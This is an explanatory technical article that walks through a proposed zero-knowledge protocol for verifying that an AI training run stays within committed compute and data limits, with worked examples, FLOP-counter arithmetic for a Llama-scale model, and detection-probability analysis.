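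Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe genesis as binding the procedure to the physical cluster. The network anchor provides this link, because the arithmetic alone would give the same numbers on any machine with the same rounding behaviour. In the formal version of the protocol, the anchor computes a keyed hash of the traffic during the genesis step, and the traffic from the committed computation must match it. The trainer and the anchor share the key and keep it from the auditor, who could otherwise test guesses about the traffic.

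The paper is inconsistent about whether the real run continues from W₁. In the main protocol, W₁ is the first link of the chain, so the run would continue from weights that the auditor's batch had already changed. The formal appendix treats genesis separately from the numbered steps and derives all of those steps' batches from the committed seed, which suggests that the run restarts from W₀. One step on random data would not hurt a long run, but the choice determines whether the genesis step is part of the run or shares only the commitment with it.

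### A worked example with two layers

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate an ordinary training step with a two-layer network on two machines. With a version that has six weights, a reader can follow genesis by hand.

The network computes f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Machine 1 holds W₁ and machine 2 holds W₂. The loss is half the squared error, and the optimiser subtracts one eighth of the gradient from each weight. The initial weights are

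- W₁ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, −1], with the semicolon separating the rows
- W₂ = [1, 1]

The trainer writes the two layers, the loss, the optimiser, the number formats and the split between machines into the specification. It builds Merkle trees over the six weights and over a dataset of four examples, adds the claim max_steps = 100, and publishes h. The auditor then draws position 3 but does not see the example there, which is x = (1, 2) with the target 3.

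Machine 1 calculates W₁ · x = (2, −1.5), applies ReLU to get (2, 0), and sends that to machine 2. Machine 2 calculates the prediction 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The target was 3, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient at the output is −1. The gradient for W₂ is −1 × (2, 0) = (−2, 0). Machine 2 sends (−1, −1) back to machine 1, where ReLU blocks the second value because its input was negative. The gradient for W₁ is therefore [−1, −2; 0, 0]. After the update the weights are

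- W₁ = [1.125, 0.75; 0.5, −1]
- W₂ = [1.25, 1]

With these weights, the prediction for the same example is about 3.28, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.04. The trainer publishes Merkle roots for the input, the intermediate results, the gradients and the new weights. The network anchor has recorded hashes of the two messages, (2, 0) and (−1, −1).

Suppose the auditor now asks about the first entry of W₁ · x. Inside the zkVM, the checker opens the example against R(dataset) and the first row of W₁ against R(W₀). It calculates 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and confirms that this number is in the tree the trainer published for that result. It looks up ReLU(2) = 2 in a table and checks that the same 2 appears at the right place in the message that the anchor hashed. For the update it calculates 1 − (−1)/8 = 1.125 and compares this with the new weights.

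If the trainer had secretly used a step size of one quarter, the first weight would be 1.25. The committed specification gives 1.125, so the proof would fail. If the trainer had hashed 1.125 but continued training from 1.25, this check would pass, and later checks would have to detect the mismatch.

In a network this small, the checker can recalculate everything. The paper's own example has layers 1,024 numbers wide and checks 100 entries per result, which takes about 25 million equations. With 100 checks, an error in 1% of the entries would go undetected 37% of the time, so the full design uses thousands of checks.

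### What the auditor learns

In this example, the auditor learns that the trainer holds some training example at position 3 and that one step on it agreed with the secret specification. The auditor does not learn the training example, the six weights, the gradients or the specification itself. Verifying the proof takes milliseconds on a laptop.

The auditor sees the public claims, the Merkle roots, the anchor's hashes and the positions it chose. Since the trainer publishes roots for every layer, anyone can count the layers, and can estimate the model's size from the storage it needs or from regulatory filings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that outsiders can infer nothing else about the architecture from the public data, but their appendix also lists the length of the run and its public training settings among the things an auditor sees. A competitor might find the training schedule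 useful. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim privacy only for proofs that the trainer makes one after another within an audit, and leave open what an auditor could learn from many sessions at once.

### What one step cannot prove

The genesis proof covers only one step. After passing it, the trainer could switch to a larger model, another dataset or a different optimiser, and only the proofs during the run can catch this. The genesis proof also does not limit total compute. It confirms how one step works, so the auditor can rely on the FLOPs per step calculated from the specification, but the total also depends on how many steps the trainer takes.

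The proof also does not show where the starting weights, W₀, came from. The genesis step would pass whether they were fresh random numbers or the product of six months of earlier training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this gap to a future extension.

### Verifiable fine-tuning, the closest precursor

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar commitment eight months earlier. Before fine-tuning begins, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the initial weights and a hash of a policy manifest. A registry can record the three values so that the trainer cannot replace them later.

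The manifest covers much of what the specification and the claims cover in the later design. It lists the sources and licences of the data, the code that prepared them, the rule for drawing batches, the optimiser settings, the parts of the model that may change, and the permitted numerical error. It can also set quotas. In one simulated policy, medical examples could make up at most 5% of each epoch, or pass through the data. Formally, the trainer proves for every epoch that

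Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

where eₜ marks the examples used at step t, M assigns each example to its categories, and γ holds the maximum for each category. The trainer fixes the quota in advance and has to keep proving that it holds, which makes it an ex-ante limit on data. Its weakness is that the categories come from labels attached to the examples. If a trainer labels a medical record as general text, the proof counts it as general text. The claims about data in the later design avoid this by running a public classifier on sampled examples inside the proof.

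The verifier can check the choice of batches in two ways. With public sampling, both sides derive the positions from a shared seed, and anyone can recalculate which examples belong to a step. With private sampling, the positions stay secret, and the trainer proves only that the examples are in the committed dataset and within the quotas. The auditor does not choose the batch in either case, and does not need to, because the trainer proves every step from the initial weights to the final ones. The proof of the first step serves as a genesis proof.

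Proving every step is feasible because the method trains only small additions to the model, called LoRA adapters. For a weight matrix W, the adapter adds a product BA of two thin matrices and leaves W frozen. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as the natural starting point for proofs of training, since the large base model stays fixed. Pre-training changes every weight, so the approach does not apply to it.

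The arithmetic also differs. Akgül and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a small unit, and accept results within a set tolerance. This suits proof systems, but GPUs do not calculate this way in ordinary training, and it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%. They report 16.8 seconds of proving time per step at rank 8, but they do not name the base model, so it is hard to judge what that implies for other models.

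In their method, the initial weights are public, so a verifier can download the base model, hash it and compare the result with the commitment. This shows whether the trainer committed to that model, a question the genesis proof leaves open. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also gives the verifier the full initial state, and has the trainer commit to the update rule through a hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep W₀ private, so a verifier can't make this simple check. If a run really starts from random numbers, keeping W₀ private protects little more than the model's dimensions.

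None of this requires a limit on compute. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), also proves training on a committed dataset without requiring the trainer to fix the number of iterations in advance. The trainer can therefore stop when the model is good enough, but a treaty partner who wants to know the maximum beforehand would need the trainer to commit to a number and count towards it at every step.

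## Carrying the limits through the run

Checking a run against a limit requires a record of every step that the trainer cannot rewrite later. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this record is the public hash chain. The auditor later picks some steps at random and asks for proofs about them. Each proof also includes a running total, which must stay below the committed limit.

### What the trainer records at each step

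Each layer of a language model takes in a table of numbers, or tensor, with one row per token, and outputs another of the same shape. The attention part of the layer computes three more tensors (queries, keys and values) and combines them so that each token can draw on the others. While the GPUs train, a parallel process builds a Merkle tree over each of six tensors in every layer: the input, the queries, the keys, the values, the attention output and the layer's output. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so one step produces 756 roots. For a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, the six tensors total about 35 GB across all layers, while the 756 roots, at 32 bytes each, total 24 kilobytes.

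All six tensors belong to the forward pass. A proof about the backward pass or the optimiser also needs roots for the gradients and the new weights. The paper's small worked example publishes these roots too, but the estimate of the hashing work covers only the six forward-pass tensors.

The trainer doesn't compute a root for some intermediate results during training. GPU software for attention usually doesn't write its internal scores to memory, so the checker must recalculate an attention output from the queries, keys and values. To save work during the run, the trainer hashes the results inside a layer's feed-forward part only if the auditor asks about that step.

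The trainer then combines the roots for step t into one value, rₜ, and links it to everything before it. With h for the genesis commitment and nₜ for the network anchor's hash of the traffic, the chain is

- c₀ = H("INIT" ∥ h)
- cₜ = H("LINK" ∥ cₜ₋₁ ∥ rₜ ∥ nₜ ∥ t)

If the trainer changed one number in step 1,000 afterwards, r₁₀₀₀ and every chain value from c₁₀₀₀ onwards would change. Anyone who had saved a later value would notice. The formal appendix starts the chain from the older form of h, which leaves out the claims. An implementation would have to start from the full h to tie the chain to the limits.

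### The network anchor

A hash chain shows that the trainer has not changed its record, but the trainer could have invented the record. It could run a small honest computation to show the auditor while most of the cluster did something else. The network anchor is meant to make this harder by giving the auditor a second record that the trainer did not write.

The stronger form of the anchor is a passive tap that the auditor owns and installs on the links between machines. It copies the traffic at full speed, strips out header fields that vary between transmissions, and builds a Merkle tree over the rest. The weaker form runs on a programmable network card in the trainer's servers. The card starts only with signed firmware, proves its identity with a built-in key (attestation), and reports the same kind of Merkle root. The card is only the interim version because a state might be able to tamper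 with its firmware or supply chain.

Neither form covers the traffic inside a server. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes servers with eight GPUs each. The trainers split every large matrix product among the eight, and the partial results travel over internal links that no tap can reach. The anchor would still cover the data passing between the 16 groups of layers and the weights and gradients exchanged among 128 copies of the model.

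The trainer's trees use the hash function Poseidon, which takes about 75 equations per basic operation inside a proof, compared with about 7,500 for SHA-256. The anchor's trees use SHA-256, which network hardware computes far faster than Poseidon. Even so, the current Nvidia card computes it at only about 10 GB per second, a fifth of what one 400-gigabit link can carry.

A tree also lets the checker verify a small piece of a message. If a 1 GB message had only a single hash, the checker would have to hash the whole gigabyte again inside the proof, which takes about 10¹¹ equations. A tree over pieces of 16 to 64 kilobytes reduces this to between 2 and 8 million.

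The harder problem is matching bytes on the wire to numbers in the model. Nvidia's communication library has no stable public format for this. When machines add up gradients in a ring, the links also carry partial sums that match no tensor in the trainer's record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the mapping the central open engineering problem of the anchor. They suggest a modified version of the library, a small extra program that writes a standard copy of each message, or a special mode that Nvidia would have to support.

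### Choosing what to check

As with the genesis proof, the trainer must not know in advance what the auditor will check. The auditor therefore draws a random number, the audit seed, before training and publishes a commitment to it. The trainer publishes its chain during the run. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last chain value, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. A fixed public rule turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and entries to check. The early commitment also prevents the auditor from reading the record and then choosing a seed that selects a particular step.

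The security analysis assumes one seed, revealed once, after the last step, so the auditor gets the step proofs only when the weights already exist. This conflicts with the aim of enforcing a limit during the run. In the main text, the auditor can challenge the trainer at any time and can choose the next step to challenge based on the roots published so far.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a solution in which the auditor divides the run into windows and gives each its own seed. At the end of a window, the auditor freezes that part of the chain and reveals the seed, and the trainer must supply its proofs before deleting the data. A public source of randomness could replace the auditor's seeds. They add that the windowed variant would need its own security analysis, because the numbers they calculated for the single seed do not apply to it. This variant is the relevant one for anyone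 who wants a warning during the run.

Storage limits the length of a window. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 GB, and the design keeps the last 100 copies, or 81 TB. At the speed Meta reports, a step takes about six seconds, so 100 steps last ten minutes. Keeping the weights from all 257,000 steps of the example below would take 208 petabytes, while Meta's storage system for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes. It is more practical to save complete states periodically and recompute the steps in between on request. If the trainer cannot open an entry the seed has selected, the auditor rejects the run and does not draw another entry.

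### One step proof, from challenge to acceptance

Suppose the seed selects step 120,000 of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and within it the queries of layer 40. Each entry in that table is a sum of 16,384 products, formed from one row of the layer's input and one column of a weight matrix. (The layer first rescales its input, which the checker verifies separately.)

1. The auditor reveals the seed. Anyone can compare it with the early commitment and derive the same list of 4,605 entries.
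2. The trainer loads the weights as they stood before step 120,000, or recomputes them from a saved state, and runs the relevant part of the step again on its GPUs. This works only if the repetition gives identical bits.
3. For each entry on the list, the trainer passes the input row, the weight column and the result to the checker inside the zkVM, together with their Merkle openings.
4. The checker hashes the private specification and compares the hash with the one in the genesis commitment. It then verifies the openings against the roots in the chain.
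5. It performs the 16,384 multiplications and additions in the order the specification gives, with the same rounding, and requires exactly the recorded result.
6. If the number also crossed the network, the checker looks for it at the right place in the anchor's record.
7. It adds the FLOPs of the step to the running total and compares the total with the limit.
8. The zkVM produces the proof. The auditor verifies it, confirms that the roots it refers to are the ones in the public chain and the anchor's record, and accepts.

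Step 5 alone takes about 6.8 billion equations, which is a small challenge by the standards of this design.

The proof shows that the queries follow from the input the trainer recorded. If the trainer invented that input, the proof still passes, and the error lies one layer earlier. The checker therefore also requires each layer's output root to equal the next layer's input root. Between steps, it requires the new weights to follow from the old weights and the gradients under the declared optimiser. The auditor can ask for one operation, one layer, several layers in a row or a complete step. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 challenges to single operations, 500 to single layers, 100 to chains of six layers and 10 to whole steps.

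Random challenges to training steps are an older idea. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, in which a cloud company that trains a model for a customer proves that it ran randomly chosen iterations correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine these challenges with the network record and the committed limits.

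### The running counter

For a compute limit, the running total follows the rule

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(arch_spec, t), with F(t) ≤ max_total_flops

F_step is the number of operations that the specification implies for step t. The update takes one addition and one comparison, adding fewer than 100 equations to a proof that may otherwise need billions.

The trainer proves only a sample of the steps, so it is unclear where the proof for step 120,000 gets F(119,999) if nobody has proved step 119,999. zkVMs usually handle this with recursion. *zkStruDul* (2025), a paper on programming such proofs, explains that each new proof first verifies an earlier proof that all previous steps were correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on recursion when they write that a cumulative proof passes only if all intermediate steps obey the limit. But their appendix describes proofs for sampled steps only,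 and fully proving every step is far from feasible at this scale.

The two statements are compatible if the counter and the training are treated separately. F_step depends only on the specification and the step number, so the checker can calculate F(120,000) from the specification and the length of the chain, without looking at any weights. The total is exact for every step, but it counts only declared operations. The evidence that the cluster performed those operations and no others comes from the sampled step proofs and the network anchor.

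The fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues doesn't have this split. The trainer proves every step and folds the proofs into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, so the counters for data quotas record what the proven computation used. In the pre-training design, even the formal definition of a valid run leaves out the counter, and none of its seven conditions includes a FLOP limit.

Publishing the counter would also reveal more about the model than the counter's designers seem to intend. They describe it as a public value in each step proof, so anyone could divide F(t) by t to get the FLOPs per step, then divide that by six times the number of tokens per step to get the number of parameters. The trainer can avoid this by keeping the total private and proving only that it is below the limit.

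### A limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a 405-billion-parameter model

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per step. By the short formula, one step takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP then allows about 257,000 steps. Since every step uses the same number of FLOP, the FLOP limit is a limit on the number of steps. The trainer could prove at the start that F_step is no more than 3.9 × 10¹⁹, and anyone could then check the limit by counting the entries in the chain. The more detailed count for this model is about 7% higher, which would lower the limit to about 241,000 steps. The checker's counting rule therefore has to be public and fixed before the run, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not give one.

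Real runs are less regular. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B with 4 million tokens per step because small batches make early training more stable, then doubled the number twice. On that schedule the same limit works out as follows:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens in this phase | FLOPs in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 63 | 252 million | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 million | 358,700 | 2.87 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
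| 16 million | 77,800 | 1.25 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | about 437,000 | 4.12 trillion | 10²⁵ |

The run reaches the limit after 4.12 trillion tokens under either schedule, but after 257,000 steps under one and 437,000 under the other. (Meta's actual budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the real run went far beyond this point.) A cap on steps therefore limits compute only if the trainer also commits to a batch size. A trainer that committed only to max_steps = 437,000 could use batches of 16 million tokens from the beginning and use 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs without breaking its commitment.

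The design allows a batch-size schedule, since F_step may depend on t. But the specification describes one step, with fixed dimensions for each matrix product, so the trainer would have to commit to a version for each batch size and to the steps at which it switches. The trainer could also fix the size of the pieces that each GPU processes and change only how many of them make up a step.

Longer sequences also raise the count. Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens and raised the length in six stages to about 131,000 near the end. If each token attends only to earlier ones, attention adds about 4% to the short formula's result at 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072. A counter that used the short formula throughout would miss most of the increase. The specification records the sequence length, so a counter that goes through the specification operation by operation can include attention.

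### Work that the counter may leave out

If a trainer saves memory by recomputing all the intermediate results of the forward pass, each step includes a second forward pass, and the chips perform 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the 6 in the short formula. The counter could then show 10²⁵ FLOPs when the chips had performed 1.33 × 10²⁵. The second pass produces the same numbers as the first, so no check on the recorded tensors would reveal it.

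Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave unclear whether recomputation counts. Their schema requires the specification to cover every operation in a training step, which, read strictly, would include repeated operations, but it has no entry for recomputation. Excluding recomputation would agree with the EU's rule. It also seems the better choice for a limit meant to track what a model can do, because recomputation adds nothing to what the model learns. Meta's engineers avoided recomputation altogether at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens.

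Restarts are a bigger gap, since every large run has them. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. After each one, the trainer goes back to the last saved state and repeats the steps since then. At the same rate, a run of 257,000 steps would have roughly 150 interruptions. If it lost 50 steps each time, it would repeat about 7,500 steps, or about 3% of the limit.

The chain has one entry per step number, and a faithful repetition of step 5,000 gives the same entry again, so the counter would not include the repeated work. The network anchor would still measure the traffic both times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to catch extra steps by comparing the amount of traffic with the length of the chain, so an honest restart would look like extra steps. The protocol needs a rule for restarts, perhaps a special chain entry in which the trainer announces the restart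 and the step it goes back to. The parties would also have to agree beforehand whether repeated steps count toward the limit.

### Claims about steps, hours and training regime

The same kind of counter works for anything that can only grow, such as total steps, tokens or steps in a given regime. It doesn't work for shares, which can fall as well as rise. The share of program code in the data so far might be 8% in the first week and 4% at the end, so a trainer that promised "at most 5% code" would have to say when the promise applies.

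Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also list GPU-hours among the possible compute claims, but these are harder to prove than FLOPs. The checker can work out the number of chips from the specification, which gives the type of chip and how the trainer divides the work. However, nothing in the computation depends on how long it took, so a limit on GPU-hours would need trustworthy timestamps from outside the proof.

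A claim about the regime, such as that the run includes no reinforcement learning, depends on the structure of the specification. Pre-training batches come from a dataset that existed before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its training texts during the run, so the trainer cannot have committed to them beforehand. The checker can confirm that the specification contains only pre-training operations, and sampled step proofs can confirm that the batches came from the committed dataset. A regime claim would also need a separate field for the loss, which the published schema lacks.

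A claim of "no reinforcement learning" covers the training method but gives little information about where the data came from. For Llama 3, Meta had a model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, picked the best with a second model trained on human preferences, and fine-tuned on the chosen answers with an ordinary next-token loss. A trainer could generate examples this way in advance and put them in the pre-training dataset. The run would satisfy the claim, although the model would get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Parties who care about that benefit would also need a claim about the data.

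### Claims about data

For a claim about the dataset's content, the data_filter_hash entry fixes a public classifier, a program that flags a certain kind of text, so the trainer cannot switch to a more lenient one later. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset, the trainer opens them inside the zkVM, and the zkVM runs the classifier on each example. The auditor learns how many examples the classifier flagged without seeing the text.

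How many examples are enough? Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues refer to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, but give no number. If p is the true share of flagged examples and q is the share in a random sample of n, then the probability that p exceeds q by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a one-in-a-million chance of error, n must be at least ln(10⁶) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 69,000, regardless of the dataset's size. So if the trainer promises that less than 3% of the dataset is medical text, and the classifier flags 2% of 69,000 random examples, the auditor can accept the promise.

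A tighter margin requires a much larger sample, because the sample size grows with the square of the precision. A margin of a tenth of a point takes 6.9 million examples. The bound is tighter when the classifier flags nothing. If 69,000 random examples are all clean, the true share is below 0.02%, with the same one-in-a-million chance of error. But 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token dataset is still 3 billion tokens, assuming examples of equal length, which is more than enough for a collection of papers on dangerous viruses. Such claims therefore suit broad categories of data much better than small, dangerous ones.

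The classifier is the other weak point. Each sampled example needs a proof of the classifier's calculation, which favours a small, simple classifier. The classifier is also public, so a trainer can test documents against it and rewrite any that are flagged until they pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that content whose meaning is disguised is harder to catch than hidden compute.

The sample also has to reflect how often the run uses each example. If a run draws one part of the dataset ten times and another part once, a sample that treats all positions in the dataset alike will misstate each part's share of the training. These shares can also change during a run, as when Meta raised the share of mathematical and non-English text while training Llama 3.

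### Public limits, private limits and results known only at the end

Keeping the claims private and opening single entries on request makes sense for commercially sensitive details, such as which filter a company applies to its data, but much less sense for compute. A trainer could commit to a secret limit as high as 10³⁰ FLOPs and then prove at every step that it was within that limit. A trainer that had broken a secret promise could also decline to open it. A rival that holds back its own run in exchange needs to see the compute limit before the run starts.

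Some properties, mainly the size of the final weights and the model's score on a test, can't be limits of this kind because nobody knows them until training ends. For these, the trainer makes one proof at the end about the final weights and the completed chain. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a related proof that a finished model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs the auditor chose. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Neither proof shows how much compute the trainer used. Before training, the trainer can promise to run a particular test and publish a proof of the result, whatever it is.

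### When a check fails

In the example with constant batches, F(t) passes 10²⁵ at step 257,202 and the checker's comparison fails. The trainer can no longer produce a valid proof for that step or any later one, so it gets no certificate for the complete run. The failed check does not affect the chips, and proofs about earlier steps remain valid because those steps stayed within the limit.

In practice, the auditor would probably see only that a proof is missing. The trainer may have passed the limit, lost an old saved state, missed a deadline or found a bug in its software. Hardware faults can also silently change a number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size, although a random check would seldom land on one. They treat every missing or late proof as a failure, because otherwise a trainer that had cheated could blame a broken disk.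 An honest trainer with a broken disk therefore also loses its certificate, and the regulator or treaty partner has to decide what to do about an uncertified run that may still be going on.

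## Detecting undeclared compute, and how strong the guarantee is

The running counter adds up only the operations the trainer declared. If the cluster performs more, the counter can stay below the limit for the whole run, so the auditor also needs evidence that the declared and actual amounts agree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list four ways a trainer could hide a larger run to appear under a regulatory threshold: using a wider model, a deeper model, more data or more steps than declared. They argue that each leaves a trace much easier to find than an arbitrary error somewhere in the training.

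### A wider or deeper model

The trainer has committed to the initial weights with a Merkle tree, whose shape depends on how many weights it holds. A square matrix with 16,384 rows has 2²⁸ weights, so opening one weight in a tree over that matrix takes 28 hashes. If the real matrix had 18,432 rows, it would have about 340 million weights, and an opening would take 29 hashes. In a tree over the whole model, every later matrix would also start at a different position. The checker works out the expected position and opening length from the specification, so opening a single weight in the genesis proof should expose the difference.

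This check assumes that the tree holds the weights the cluster actually trains. The genesis step provides some evidence of this, because the network anchor's record must match the traffic of the committed computation. During the run, the machines exchange a gradient for every weight, so training a wider model would also generate more traffic than the specification implies.

Suppose the specification lists 126 layers and the real model has 140. According to the specification, the output head, which turns the last layer's output into predictions, takes its input from layer 126. In the real run it took its input from layer 140, so its results do not follow from the recorded input. In the backward pass, the gradient reaching layer 126 has come through 14 undeclared layers, so it differs from the one the checker calculates. The anchor would also detect more traffic than 126 layers produce.

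The designers expect a single challenge to expose any of these discrepancies. The challenge must cover the end of the declared layers, and it needs recorded roots for the output head and the gradients, which are not among the six tensors the trainer hashes in each layer. Repeating a step must also give identical bits, or honest runs would fail too.

### More data

The specification contains the seed that determines which dataset positions make up each batch. If a batch contained a document from outside the committed dataset, the trainer could not produce a valid opening for that document.

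Suppose the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to. Then only a share 1/α of the examples comes from the committed dataset, and a randomly chosen opening succeeds with probability 1/α. All of Q independent openings succeed with probability (1/α)^Q, so

P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

To reach 99%, α^Q has to be at least 100, which means Q ≥ ln(100) / ln(α).

| Data used, as a multiple of the committed amount (α) | Share of examples outside the commitment | Openings needed for 99% detection |
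|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 49 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 463 |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan for about ten openings, which would miss a doubling of the data about once in a thousand cases but a 10% excess 39% of the time.

The formula assumes that the trainer fixed the order of the data in advance and that the auditor picks the openings at random. It is more useful for checking which data the trainer used than how much compute. Replacing one document with another doesn't change the number of operations if the batch size and the number of steps stay the same. A second pass through the committed dataset would double the compute without using any uncommitted examples. Extra data raises total compute only if it comes with larger batches, which would change the dimensions of the matrix products, or with more steps.

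### More steps

The public chain has one entry for each declared step. When a trainer spreads a model over many machines in the usual way, the machines exchange data at every step, and the specification fixes how many exchanges a step needs. The auditor can therefore compare the anchor's count of exchanges with the length of the chain, without any cryptographic proof. If the chain has 257,000 entries and the anchor has counted enough exchanges for 300,000 steps, 43,000 steps are missing from the record.

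Of the four checks, this one depends most on hardware. The anchor has to cover every link between the machines for the whole run and detect where one exchange ends and the next begins, which is part of the unsolved problem of matching bytes to tensors. It also needs a rule for honest restarts. This dependence is a serious weakness, because training for longer is the simplest way to use more compute, and the device that would provide evidence of it does not exist yet. The designers call the anchor "disproportionately load-bearing for the trust model".

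They estimate that checking a compute claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000, which covers the genesis proof, the data openings and the anchor count. Proving 500 to 1,000 complete steps would cost $7 million to $14 million. They are reluctant to rely on the cheaper check alone, because a formal analysis could still reveal cases that the four checks miss. Claims about the content of the data need denser sampling regardless, because false ones leave less obvious traces.

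### How many entries to check

Within a sampled step, the checker recalculates only some of the numbers. Take a matrix product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or 33.5 million entries, and suppose a share f of them is wrong. A random entry is correct with probability 1 − f, so the chance that k random entries are all correct, and the check misses the error, is

P(miss) = (1 − f)^k

Setting this equal to a target τ and solving for k gives k = ln(τ) / ln(1 − f), which is close to ln(1/τ) / f when f is small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose τ = 10⁻²⁰ and f = 1%. Since ln(10²⁰) is 46.05, the approximation gives k = 4,605, the default in their design, while the exact formula gives 4,583. For the same confidence at f = 0.1%, the checker would need 46,052 entries.

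If only one of the 33.5 million entries is wrong, 4,605 checks have a 0.014% chance of finding it. The 1% figure is a tuning choice, and nobody has yet worked out how small a share of wrong entries could still help a cheating trainer. This uncertainty hardly matters for undeclared compute, because a different width or depth changes nearly every entry.

Attention has weaker protection. With 500 sampled entries, the checker misses a 1% error with a probability of 0.66%.

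### The soundness bound

The soundness error is the probability that the auditor accepts a run that broke the rules somewhere. The designers bound it by adding up the probabilities of five events:

- The trainer opens a published root to two different values, which would mean breaking the hash function.
- The auditor samples a bad step, but the layers and entries it checks there happen to be correct.
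- The auditor's sample contains no bad step at all.
- The zkVM produces a valid-looking proof of a false statement.
- The trainer learns the audit seed before the record is final, or the auditor swaps the seed afterwards.

Two further small terms cover a forged auditor's signature and any pattern in the rule that turns the seed into positions.

The main term is the chance that the auditor samples no bad steps. If a share s of the steps is bad and the auditor samples k steps, this chance is at most (1 − s)^k. For s = 1% and k = 1,000, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 23,000). Cryptographers often aim for a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accordingly describe their scheme as "detection-grade" and do not claim cryptographic certainty for the run as a whole.

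For a run of 257,000 steps, the chance depends heavily on how many steps are bad:

| Bad steps | Share of the run | Chance that 1,000 sampled steps include none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 25,700 | 10% | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 2,570 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 257 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 99.6% |

In general, 1,000 samples catch a single bad step among T with a probability of about 1,000/T.

The designers compare their method to the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory showing that a prover can write a proof so that a few random spot checks are enough to detect any error. The zkVM encodes its own proofs in a similar way, but the training record has no such encoding. If step 120,000 is wrong, the records of all other steps can still be consistent, so the auditor has to check that step to detect the error.

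A single bad step matters less for a compute limit than for the history of the weights. One step is 1/257,000 of the total compute, and a model that is wider or deeper than declared makes every step wrong. But if the weights after step 120,000 do not follow from the weights before it, later step proofs still confirm that training was correct from that point on, even though nothing has been proved about the weights it started from.

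The figure of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ also depends on sampling 1,000 steps. Proving each of them completely would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the $100 million training budget in the paper's example. The cheaper mix of challenges, priced at $326,000, includes only ten complete steps, which would have a 90% chance of missing corruption in 1% of steps. The mix also contains 10,000 challenges to single operations, which would almost certainly detect the corruption if every operation in the bad steps were wrong. But a step of this model has about 2,600 matrix products, and if only one were wrong in each bad step, the 10,000 challenges would detect an error only about 4% of the time.

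The bound gives no guarantee for attention, because the formula multiplies the 0.66% chance of a miss by the number of sampled steps and layers, and the result is greater than 1. This is partly an artefact of the formula, which adds up the chances of a miss in every sampled step even though a single hit would be enough to expose the trainer.

### What enforces the limit

The claim that a trainer "cannot exceed a committed bound" without breaking the zkVM's proof system is true only of the declared total, because the counter takes the size of each step from the specification and most steps have no proof.

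The paper's formal appendix describes the guarantee more carefully than its main text does. It defines a universal relation, which requires every step of the run to be correct, and a sampled version. In the sampled version, the auditor checks the commitments, the program, the rule for drawing batches and the genesis step, but checks the training steps, their operations and the links between layers only at the sampled positions. The proofs establish the sampled version, so to conclude anything about the whole run, the auditor also has to account for the probability that sampling missed an incorrect step.

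The limit therefore depends on several checks. The specification and the length of the chain give the declared total. The shape of the weight tree and the check at the output head show that the real model is no larger than the declared one. The dataset openings show that the batches came from the committed data, and the anchor's count shows that there were no extra steps.

It would be more accurate to say that a trainer cannot obtain a certificate for a declared total above the limit, and that a real total far above the declared one would very probably be detected, provided the anchor is honest and sees all traffic between the machines. That is still a much stronger guarantee than regulators have today. Against Shavit's covert adversary, who cheats only if it can still appear compliant, a 99% chance of detection would be almost as good as 99.996%. More samples would therefore add little,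 and most of the remaining doubt is about the anchor.

### Proving every step

Incrementally verifiable computation would verify the steps that sampling skips. It applies recursion to the training itself, not only to the counter, so the final proof covers every step and remains short. If even one step were bad, the trainer could not produce that proof, whereas sampling would catch the step 0.4% of the time.

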